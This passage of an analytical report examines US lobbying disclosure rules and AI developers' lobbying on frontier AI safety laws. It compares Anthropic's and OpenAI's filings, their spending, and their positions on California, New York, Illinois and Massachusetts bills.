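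The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, who receive the filings, consider a bill number inadequate by itself, because a client may care about only one provision of a long bill. They want descriptions that let the public identify the issue without looking anything up. But their guidance does not have the force of law, and they can only request corrections and refer cases to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia. Knowingly breaking the Act can lead to a civil fine of up to $200,000 and, if done corruptly, up to five years in prison.

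The amount is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a lobbying firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000. Companies have a lot of freedom in how they estimate. One may ask its staff to track the percentage of their time spent on lobbying, while another may report the whole budget of its Washington office. A small difference between two companies' totals may therefore reflect different methods of estimating.

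Companies can also choose between accounting methods. Method A uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which leave out lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" lobbying (appeals to the public to contact their representatives). Method B uses the tax-law definitions for charities, and Method C uses those for businesses and trade associations. The tax definitions include state and grassroots lobbying but cover fewer executive branch officials.

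Suppose two companies each spend $1 million lobbying Congress, $500,000 lobbying state legislatures and $2 million on advertisements urging voters to call their representatives. If one uses Method A, it reports $1 million. If the other uses Method C, which follows the tax-law definition of lobbying, it reports $3.5 million and may not subtract the state and grassroots spending. A company must use the same method for a full calendar year.

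The company and each of its lobbyists also file an LD-203 twice a year, reporting contributions totalling $200 or more to any federal candidate, party committee or leadership PAC (a fund that a politician uses to support other politicians). They also report payments for events that honour officials, and gifts to presidential libraries and inaugural committees. The form does not cover contributions to state candidates, and executives who are not lobbyists do not file one. It is therefore a poor guide to what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts at more than $180 million.

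### One Anthropic filing and one OpenAI filing

Anthony Cimino signed Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter on 20 July 2026, the day it was due. Nicole Diaz signed OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 on 20 January 2026, also the day it was due.

| Part of the form | Anthropic, April to June 2026 | OpenAI, October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.97 million | $890,000 |
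| General issue codes | Seven: computing, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy, labour | Three: computing, copyright, science |
| Numbered bills | Twelve | None |
| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Labor |
| In-house lobbyists named | Seven | Four |
| For or against any bill | Not stated | Not stated |

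Anthropic listed 25 items under the computing code. Several are bills on chips and export controls, including the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. For the last of these, Anthropic added "distillation", which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Other items concern military and intelligence uses of AI, children's online safety, and AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic also listed the annual defence bill, the federal budget and a Commerce Department rule on the spread of AI technology abroad.

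None of the twelve bill titles mentions audits, frontier models or state law. Lobbying on binding safety rules would most naturally fall under two general entries, "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". Either could cover a request for compulsory audits, a federal ceiling on state rules, or both. Some bill descriptions are hardly more useful. For example, next to the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, Anthropic wrote that it had lobbied on matters related to artificial intelligence.

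OpenAI's filing gives much less detail. Its entire description under the computing code is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The science entry is the same except that it lists privacy instead of copyright, and the copyright entry is only "Artificial intelligence, copyright". The filing does not show whether OpenAI lobbied on a particular AI bill that quarter.

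That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the rules, since its lobbyists may have discussed these subjects without discussing a bill. It also doesn't show that OpenAI is less willing than Anthropic to accept regulation. Anthropic gave more detail, which makes it easier to check which subjects it lobbied on, but a company that opposed all twelve bills could have filed the same list.

A company's filings are more informative when compared over time. Anthropic's (2026) first-quarter report used three issue codes, named three numbered bills and listed contacts with only Congress and the White House. By the second quarter, the company had added contacts with Commerce and Treasury. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, its models went offline, and the company had to negotiate. This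 is one likely reason for the added contacts, and it has little to do with safety legislation.

New lobbyists must also list the senior government or congressional jobs they held in the previous 20 years. Anthropic reported three new lobbyists in the first quarter. One had worked for the House Financial Services Committee, another was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and the third was a congressman's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. These details show what access Anthropic was buying, but not what it wanted to achieve with that access.

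### How much the developers have spent

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. For comparison, it includes Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips. A dash means the sources named below give no figure.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 0.80 in first half | 0.56 in Q1, 0.89 in Q4 | 1.02 | 1.20 | – |
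| Meta | over 10 | – | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | over 10 (Alphabet) | – | 13.10 (Alphabet) | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | over 10 | – | 9.36 | about 2.4 | 2.69 | – |
| Nvidia | – | about 0.7 | 4.9 | about 1.2 | 1.25 | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from Legilist, a website that republishes the filings. They include Anthropic's amendment of its total for the second quarter of 2025 from $910,000 to $920,000. OpenAI's early totals come from *AI Lobby Expands*, and its total for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman*. The large companies' 2025 totals are Bloomberg's, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and their 2023 amounts come from Henshall (2024) in TIME.

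The second-quarter figures for 2026 are CNBC's, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Microsoft's first-quarter figure is calculated from the 13% rise that CNBC reported, and Nvidia's is based on the assumption that its spending held steady, as described in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), whose title also suggests that AI companies have begun lobbying on antitrust.

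Anthropic's lobbying spending grew from $100,000 in its first quarter as a registered lobbying organisation to $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026. It was already lobbying before it registered in March 2024, but its own filings don't show that earlier work. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that in 2024 Anthropic increased its outside lobbyists from three to five and hired its first in-house lobbyist.

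There is little lobbying data to compare for xAI. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that X, the social network in the same corporate group, spent $190,000 in the second quarter, but gives no figure for xAI itself. If SpaceX lobbied on xAI's behalf, the cost would appear among SpaceX's expenses. The missing total is therefore not evidence that xAI stays out of politics, especially since its owner can call officials himself.

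### What the money is for

These totals cover everything a company lobbies on. According to Axios, in the first quarter of 2026 Meta lobbied on privacy, encryption and cross-border data transfers, and both Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety, copyright, chips and worker training. Microsoft's subjects included tax, digital trade, software patents and AI in education. Nvidia lobbied on export controls, which determine where it can sell its chips.

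Anthropic and OpenAI sell fewer kinds of product, but their lobbying totals also cover a mix of subjects. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that quarter over how the military could use its models, and it listed military procurement and its own acceptable use policy among its subjects. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, which affects what it may train its models on, and on cloud computing and infrastructure. A company would have commercial reasons to lobby on all of these subjects whether it supported or opposed collective regulation.

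Companies don't have to divide their lobbying total by subject, so researchers have to invent a method. congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* splits the amount in each filing evenly among the issues listed. This method would assign about $281,000 to each of the seven general issue codes in Anthropic's second-quarter filing. Health care, with one entry and three lobbyists, would receive as much as computing, with 25 entries and seven lobbyists. The science code, which lists the same 25 entries as computing, would receive another $281,000.

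Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) searches five years of data for lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, which avoids having to divide the money between issues. This better measures how many people are involved, but it cannot distinguish a lobbyist who raised AI once from one who worked on nothing else. Henshall wrote in 2024 that the exact amount spent on AI lobbying was unknown, and the filing rules make it hard to find out.

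More importantly, a company's spending doesn't show its position. In POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the article also notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the lobbying aims both to deter regulation and to win government support for the industry. Either Steinhauser or Kak may be right about a particular company, but nobody can tell from the filings.

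In the earlier calculation's terms, a large lobbying budget has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it, by a count that POGO cites, so companies have good reason to hire lobbyists whether or not they support binding rules. Doubling the budget may show that a company considers Congress more important than before, but it should hardly change an observer's estimate of whether the company would vote for such rules.

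Evidence of what lobbyists ask for in private is much more useful, but it comes from outside the filings. Henshall reported that companies that sounded cooperative about regulation in public tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in private. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, alleges that Meta tried to add immunity from child-safety lawsuits to the Kids Online Safety Act. A company trying to pass the bill unchanged and one trying to add that immunity could both report lobbying on children's online safety.

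### Does POGO's total count the same money twice?

Published lobbying totals can disagree even for the same companies and months. The Project On Government Oversight found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. CNBC's second-quarter figures add up to $4.42 million: $1.20 million for OpenAI, $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.25 million for Nvidia.

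Rounding cannot explain a gap of about $1.7 million. Even with the largest possible rounding errors in both of POGO's numbers, the implied total would be at least $6.0 million. Late corrections are also an unlikely cause, since Anthropic's amendment in 2025 changed its figure by only $10,000.

The discrepancy extends beyond one quarter. POGO put the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, which leaves $29.5 million for the period up to June 2026. Over that period, Anthropic's filings add up to $7.4 million and Nvidia's to about $8.1 million. OpenAI's known quarters come to $4.5 million. Four quarters are missing, but none of them can have exceeded $1.02 million, because in early 2026 Axios described that amount as OpenAI's largest ever. OpenAI's total was therefore at most about $8.6 million, and the three companies' total at most about $24 million. POGO's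 figure for the same period is at least $5 million higher.

Fees to outside lobbying firms are the most likely explanation. When a company hires a firm, the firm reports the fee as income and the company includes it in its own reported expenses. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate interpret the law to require companies to include every payment to an outside firm, whether or not that firm files its own report. Adding the firms' income to the company's expenses would count the same money twice.

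Suppose a company spends $700,000 on its own lobbying staff and pays two lobbying firms $150,000 each. It reports $1 million, and each firm reports $150,000. A researcher who adds up all three filings gets $1.3 million, counting the firms' $300,000 twice.

The amounts are plausible. According to congress.wiki, one firm, Aquia Group, reported $240,000 from Anthropic over four filings, or $60,000 each. At that rate, 28 contracts would account for the gap. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the second quarter, including those at outside firms. Alphabet and Meta had 197 of them, leaving 127 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft together. Anthropic and OpenAI name only a handful of in-house lobbyists in their filings, so outside firms probably employ many of the rest.

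Including separately registered subsidiaries could also raise a total, which may explain why Issue One reported $5.3 million for Alphabet in the second quarter while CNBC reported $3.57 million for Google. But Issue One's figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia match CNBC's exactly, so subsidiaries are a less likely explanation for POGO's higher number.

Double counting is therefore probable but not proven. Adding up the fees that every outside firm hired by the three companies reported for the second quarter would settle the question. If the fees came to about $1.7 million, they would explain the gap. POGO's total would then be more accurate only if the companies had wrongly left those fees out of their own reports.

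Until someone shows that, $4.4 million is the safer figure for the second quarter. If the companies' own totals grew by the same 23% that POGO found, they spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter, not $7.5 million. The trend is still upward with the lower figures, since Anthropic and OpenAI both set records in each of the first two quarters, counting only their own filings.

A company's own filings give its total lobbying spending, including fees to outside firms, but a complete list of the subjects it lobbied on also requires the firms' filings. The company lists the issues its own lobbyists worked on, and each firm lists the issues it handled for the company. For example, congress.wiki links Anthropic's outside lobbying to the GAIN AI Act, a bill Anthropic did not name in either of its filings from the first half of 2026.

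### What trade associations hide

When a trade association lobbies, the law treats the association as the client, not its members. A company must ask each association it belongs to what share of its dues pays for lobbying, and include that share in its own reported lobbying total. It doesn't have to name the association or report what the association lobbied for. Part of a developer's reported spending may therefore have paid for lobbying it never described, possibly against a bill it endorsed in public.

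An association must name a member as an affiliated organisation only if that member contributes more than $5,000 to its lobbying in a quarter and actively helps to plan, supervise or control that lobbying. Paying dues, attending the annual meeting and sending in a list of priorities do not count as active participation. Whether a board seat counts depends on whether the board directs the lobbying. In most cases the association can link to a list of members on its website instead of naming them in the filing.

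The lobbying form can mislead readers about which trade associations a developer belongs to. Anthropic listed no affiliated organisations in its first-quarter filing for 2026, but that part of the form is for organisations that help to fund and direct Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic could leave it blank and still belong to several trade associations. To find out which developers belong to an association, an outsider has to start with the association's own filing and published member list.

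Issue One reports that TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000. It describes them as the leading trade associations for the 11 technology companies it tracks, but this does not show that each developer belongs to both. Another trade association, the Data Center Coalition, spent $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios.

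Adding an association's spending to its members' spending also counts some money twice, because the members have already reported their dues. Issue One's total of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026 includes both kinds of spending. The error must be small, though, because TechNet and NetChoice together reported only $500,000 in the second quarter.

Membership in a trade association is weak evidence of what a developer wants. An association speaks for many companies, and a member may disagree with its position or have argued against it and lost. Helping to direct the association's lobbying is stronger evidence, and so is resigning over a bill. A developer's role in its associations matters because a company can use them to oppose regulation, as Philip Morris did with disclosure rules.

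### Campaigns, research and private meetings

A Method A filing leaves out most spending on public campaigns. In the official guidance's example, a corporation that wants a bypass built around a city pays for advertisements telling residents to contact their representatives. The corporation must report the cost of preparing its lobbying plan, but not of placing the advertisements. Anthropic used Method A in the first quarter of 2026, so a national advertising campaign about AI regulation would have added little to its reported total.

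Research counts as lobbying only if it is intended, when it is done, for use in contacts with officials. A briefing paper written for a meeting with a senator qualifies. A grant to a university or think tank for general work on AI policy usually would not, even if legislators later relied on the results. Such grants can serve the public as well as the donor, but the LD-2 does not show who paid for them.

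Lobbying filings may record the least about contacts made by a company's most senior executives. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, reports that OpenAI worked with the White House on a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government testing of AI models before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then planned meetings with officials and with lawmakers from both parties. OpenAI had to account for the cost of any lobbying he did, but it had to name him only if he met the 20% test.

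Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined a White House advisory council on AI. Such a position gives a company regular chances to influence policy, which its rivals may not have. The few million dollars in a quarterly filing do not obviously reflect the value of that access. Contacts required by a government contract or subpoena are also exempt, but arguing about policy or seeking a new contract is not.

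State lobbying is the most serious omission for a comparison of AI developers, because states have passed binding safety rules while Congress has mostly debated them. A company that uses Method A leaves state lobbying out of its federal total. A developer could spend little on federal lobbying and still work hard to pass or defeat a safety bill in California or New York. Each state keeps its own register with its own definitions and deadlines, so adding the registers together would not give a reliable national figure.

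## What did each developer do when states wrote safety laws?

State bills are better evidence than federal lobbying reports because a company that writes to a governor or testifies before a committee usually has to say whether it supports or opposes the bill. State legislators have tried to regulate frontier developers directly with five bills since 2024.

| Bill | Main duties on developers | Outside examination | Outcome |
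|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, incident reports | Compulsory audits | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Optional | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety protocol, incident reports | Dropped before signing | Signed, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's SB 53 | Yearly audit of compliance | Signed, summer 2026 |
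| Massachusetts frontier provisions | Risk reports every 180 days, on top of a safety framework | Yearly audit, plus tests of the models at least every 120 days | Passed the Senate in July 2026, still undecided |

### SB 1047 and the price of Anthropic's support

SB 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of the early bills. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing to train. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill also put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome.

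In July 2024 Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It asked him to drop a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the requirement that computing providers check their customers' identities. Its most important request was to narrow the state's power to punish a developer before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted developers to choose their own precautions and to answer in court if a catastrophe showed that those precautions had been inadequate.

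Wiener accepted much of this in August. He dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, but kept the duties on computing providers. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described the letter as support with reservations.

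Critics of the industry charge that Anthropic weakened the bill and then barely endorsed what remained. Their best argument is that a state should be able to penalize reckless AI development before it causes harm, as the police can fine a drunk driver who has not yet hit anyone. A lawsuit after a mass-casualty event comes too late for the victims. A developer bankrupted by such an event also couldn't pay the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the size of the harm suggests.

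Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so an agency that prescribed them might lock in the wrong ones. It repeated this argument a year later, when it described the technical mandates in SB 1047 as a flaw that the next bill had avoided. The amendments also had a political purpose, since the bill was more likely to become law with one frontier developer's support than with none.

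Anthropic's qualified letter is some evidence that it supported binding rules, because a company that wanted no law could more easily have opposed the bill alongside its competitors. The letter is poor evidence of how strong a law Anthropic wanted, because a company seeking a mild law might have asked for the same amendments as one seeking the strictest law that could pass. Anthropic's record is mixed on the test of what a company does when a stronger option is available, because its counter-proposal kept the safety plans but removed much of the state's power to act on them early.

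OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in the same week as Amodei's letter. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision. Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so OpenAI was choosing between SB 1047 and no binding rule for the time being. A year earlier, according to CSIS, the company had publicly advocated licences for powerful models.

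Google and Meta also sent Wiener objections. Meta had a distinctive commercial reason to object, because it was then releasing its best models for anyone to download. A developer cannot shut down every copy of a model released this way, so liability for what others did with altered versions would have cost Meta more than it would have cost Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta's open releases also gave it a public-spirited reason to object, since open models help researchers and small companies that could not train their own.

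By contrast, Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. On 26 August he wrote on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill, and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. xAI had not yet published a safety framework, so the bill would have required new work from it. But Musk was also suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, and a law that slowed the leaders might have helped him. He posted two days before the Assembly voted, which makes the post stronger evidence of his support than praise for a law already passed, though posting took little effort.

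The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The amendments Anthropic had negotiated had little to do with that objection, so there is no clear sign that they led to the veto.

### SB 53 and the duties that companies already met

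After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from academics and industry experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations. The bill relied on disclosure. A large developer had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on those risks before releasing a powerful new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state could fine a developer for breaking its published commitments, and the bill gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

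Legislators weakened the bill as it advanced. According to CSIS, they added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Developers had only to disclose whether they had used an outside evaluator. Other late changes cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties covered. In the payoff table, a fine that small does little to deter racing, so most of the law's pressure on developers has to come from publicity.

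Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 53, on 8 September 2025, less than a week before the final votes. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described Anthropic as the first large AI company to endorse the bill, while large business and technology groups still opposed it. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so it was still uncertain whether SB 53 would become law.

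The endorsement is weaker evidence of support for binding regulation because the law would place little new burden on Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies with similar practices.

Anthropic argued that a law was still worth having because, without one, developers of increasingly powerful models might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is the collective action problem from the first payoff table, applied to the future. A company that publishes its test results today may want a law that requires its rivals, and its own later managers, to keep doing so. A company that only wanted credit for its existing practices could also use this argument.

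Anthropic asked for more detail about developers' tests, for regulators to have the power to update the rules, and for attention to powerful models that might fall below the computing threshold. It did not ask for the outside evaluations that legislators had removed, though within a year it was demanding them.

No leading lab besides Anthropic backed SB 53, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), which summarises reporting by POLITICO. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that Lehane urged him not to adopt rules that could push start-ups out of California, but did not name SB 53. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sharply criticised Lehane for the letter. His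 criticism had a basis, because the bill's main duties exempted small companies.

Lehane also suggested in the letter that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so a company could have replaced a legal duty with a promise. It was reasonable to want developers to be able to use the same paperwork for several governments, but the proposal would have been stronger evidence of support for regulation if it had accepted only substitutes at least as strict as the bill.

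Trade associations were more openly hostile. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless it was amended. Google's and Meta's dues helped fund groups that objected, so legislators could hear objections without either company writing a letter. This does not show that either company directed the objections.

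### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small non-profit that was one of the bill's sponsors, as part of its court fight with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, made the subpoena public in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He said OpenAI had demanded his private communications about SB 53, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. OpenAI also subpoenaed other non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project.

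Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case against OpenAI's restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI issued the subpoenas to find out whether Musk was funding or coordinating the groups that had taken his side. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon also said that subpoenas to third parties are common in litigation, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had offered comments on making it consistent with other standards.

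The explanation fits the questions about Musk's money better than it fits a demand about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI could change its corporate structure. OpenAI's lawyers may have thought coordination over the bill would reveal coordination over the lawsuit. But OpenAI could foresee that a three-person policy staff would have to spend time and legal fees on a subpoena, whatever its purpose. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the affair did not seem great.

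The subpoenas are weak evidence about OpenAI's general view of regulation, because a company could want binding rules and still litigate aggressively against an ally of Musk. They are stronger evidence about how OpenAI treats the people who write such rules, and they cast some doubt on its claim to have been a neutral commentator on SB 53.

### New York copies California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill than SB 53 and passed the legislature before it, in June 2025. By then, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition, legislators had removed the whistleblower protections and a duty to hire outside evaluators. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated further changes before signing the bill in December. The final version replaced a test based on the cost of computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first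 violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

OpenAI had pressed Hochul to match California's law and not to exceed it, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site. It largely succeeded.

Anthropic's part is less impressive than later summaries imply. WIRED credits the company with supporting the first wave of state laws, in New York as well as California. But in June 2025, when the stricter text was on Hochul's desk, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had taken no position, and complained that the bill was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. The Assembly member Alex Bores, its co-author, answered that it did not apply to small companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law in December, once Hochul had agreed to sign the milder version. Their support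 at that stage could hardly affect the result. (Bores later became a target of the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to finance.)

### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

Illinois's SB 315 went further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped. In July, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Governor JB Pritzker had signed the bill, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it before it passed the legislature in May. According to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, both companies testified in favour at what appears to have been one of the bill's hearings, and OpenAI again cited its hope for a national standard.

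This is the best evidence in the state record that OpenAI will accept a binding rule. OpenAI endorsed a particular bill before it passed, and the bill contained a duty that the industry had fought in two other states. But the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures that the law requires, so a developer with undemanding guidelines could pass.

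According to press reports in April 2026, OpenAI also backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. That bill would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes involving their models if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI presented it as a step towards consistent national standards. Anthropic objected that it would let developers escape accountability.

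SB 3444 would have required developers to publish reports and given those that did more protection from lawsuits. Without the bill, a victim who could prove that a developer had been negligent might win damages. With it, proving negligence would no longer be enough, and a published report would become part of the developer's defence. American cigarette makers gained a similar defence from the warnings that Congress required in 1965. A sincere supporter of regulation might still accept such a trade, because the threat of ruinous lawsuits could discourage useful products and because publication would be certain, unlike lawsuits. But the trade gives developers less reason to be careful than a disclosure law that keeps liability in place.

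### Should states match each other or outdo each other?

By the spring of 2026 OpenAI had developed a strategy for the states, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Large states would pass matching laws until they amounted to a national rule, instead of Congress setting one. Lehane told Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that he wanted states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He counted California and New York as successes, although OpenAI had not endorsed California's SB 53 while the legislature was considering it, and named Illinois as the next target.

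Anthropic wants each state's safety law to go further than the last. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told WIRED that the most capable systems now need stronger safeguards than disclosure and self-reporting by developers. Anthropic had helped pass laws based on those measures a few months earlier. The company says it now wants more because the models have become much more capable. In April 2026, it had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

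OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on Illinois's SB 315 because it could serve as OpenAI's template and Anthropic's next step. Their strategies conflict when a state tries to pass anything stricter than that template.

OpenAI's case for uniformity is strongest where state laws contradict each other, for example if two states define a safety incident incompatibly, and weaker where one state only adds to another's requirements. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Frontier models are the same in every state, so a developer that has a model tested for Massachusetts does not need a second model for Ohio. In practice, the strictest large state can set the standard for the whole country. Anthropic hopes for this outcome, which OpenAI's strategy would prevent.

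A uniform standard would serve collective regulation if it were high, so the effect of reverse federalism depends on how the standard changes over time. If OpenAI supported raising it in every state at once, its strategy would resemble a strict federal law. If OpenAI defends whichever version passed most recently, that version becomes a ceiling on state rules without any act of Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, discusses Lehane's plan alongside the super PAC, partly funded by OpenAI's president, that wants Congress to override state AI laws.

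### Massachusetts divides the companies

Massachusetts legislation showed how OpenAI would respond to a higher standard. An earlier version, the state Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), resembled California's law and left outside evaluation optional. In July 2026 the Senate put much stricter provisions into an economic development bill.

The amendment, in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), distinguishes a yearly compliance audit, much like that in Illinois, from an independent evaluation of the models themselves at least once every 120 days. Evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research, and state whether they disagreed with the developer's own risk report. They would have to be financially independent of the developer, apart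 from a market-rate fee that could not depend on their findings, and would publish a version of each evaluation.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared. OpenAI asked Massachusetts to follow Illinois. Fernandez had called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

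The bill's text doesn't directly support OpenAI's warning about delay. The evaluations follow a set schedule and aren't required before a release, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The evaluations could still slow a developer indirectly, by occupying its safety staff or by producing a bad report that made a release embarrassing, though the second kind of delay is part of the bill's purpose.

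Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so developers couldn't be sure of the results or of whether they had complied, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The amendment gives this objection some support, because it allows the attorney general a year after the act takes effect to publish standards for qualifying evaluators, while the evaluations could become compulsory after about six months. For perhaps half a year, developers would have to hire evaluators without knowing who would meet the state's standards.

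A company that wanted the duty could ask for a later start date or for interim standards. OpenAI instead wrote to the negotiators on 18 and 19 August asking them to copy Illinois, which would remove the evaluations altogether. It later said that it wanted independent assessments handled federally. That could be a counter-proposal or a way of postponing the duty, depending on what OpenAI has asked of Congress. Google pointed to a fault that legislators could fix. If they fixed it and Google still objected, its original objection would look like a pretext.

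Anthropic also has a commercial reason to like this bill. It had begun publishing its own risk reports in 2026 and, on Mowshowitz's reading of its investor filing, would accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Complying would cost more for a competitor that had to build such a programme from nothing. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports the accusation that Anthropic seeks rules that could disadvantage competitors, and Anthropic's reply that its proposals cover only companies earning more than $500 million a year. That threshold would spare start-ups but not Google, OpenAI or Meta, the competitors that matter most to Anthropic.

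Anthropic seems to have expected these laws to cover it. It described SB 53 from the start as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic" and warned that the computing threshold could leave out powerful models, a concern that a company hoping to fall below the threshold would be unlikely to raise. Critics could still object that the threshold might miss Anthropic. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, as of May 2026, that put only three models above 10²⁶ calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, though outsiders have to make such estimates from limited information.

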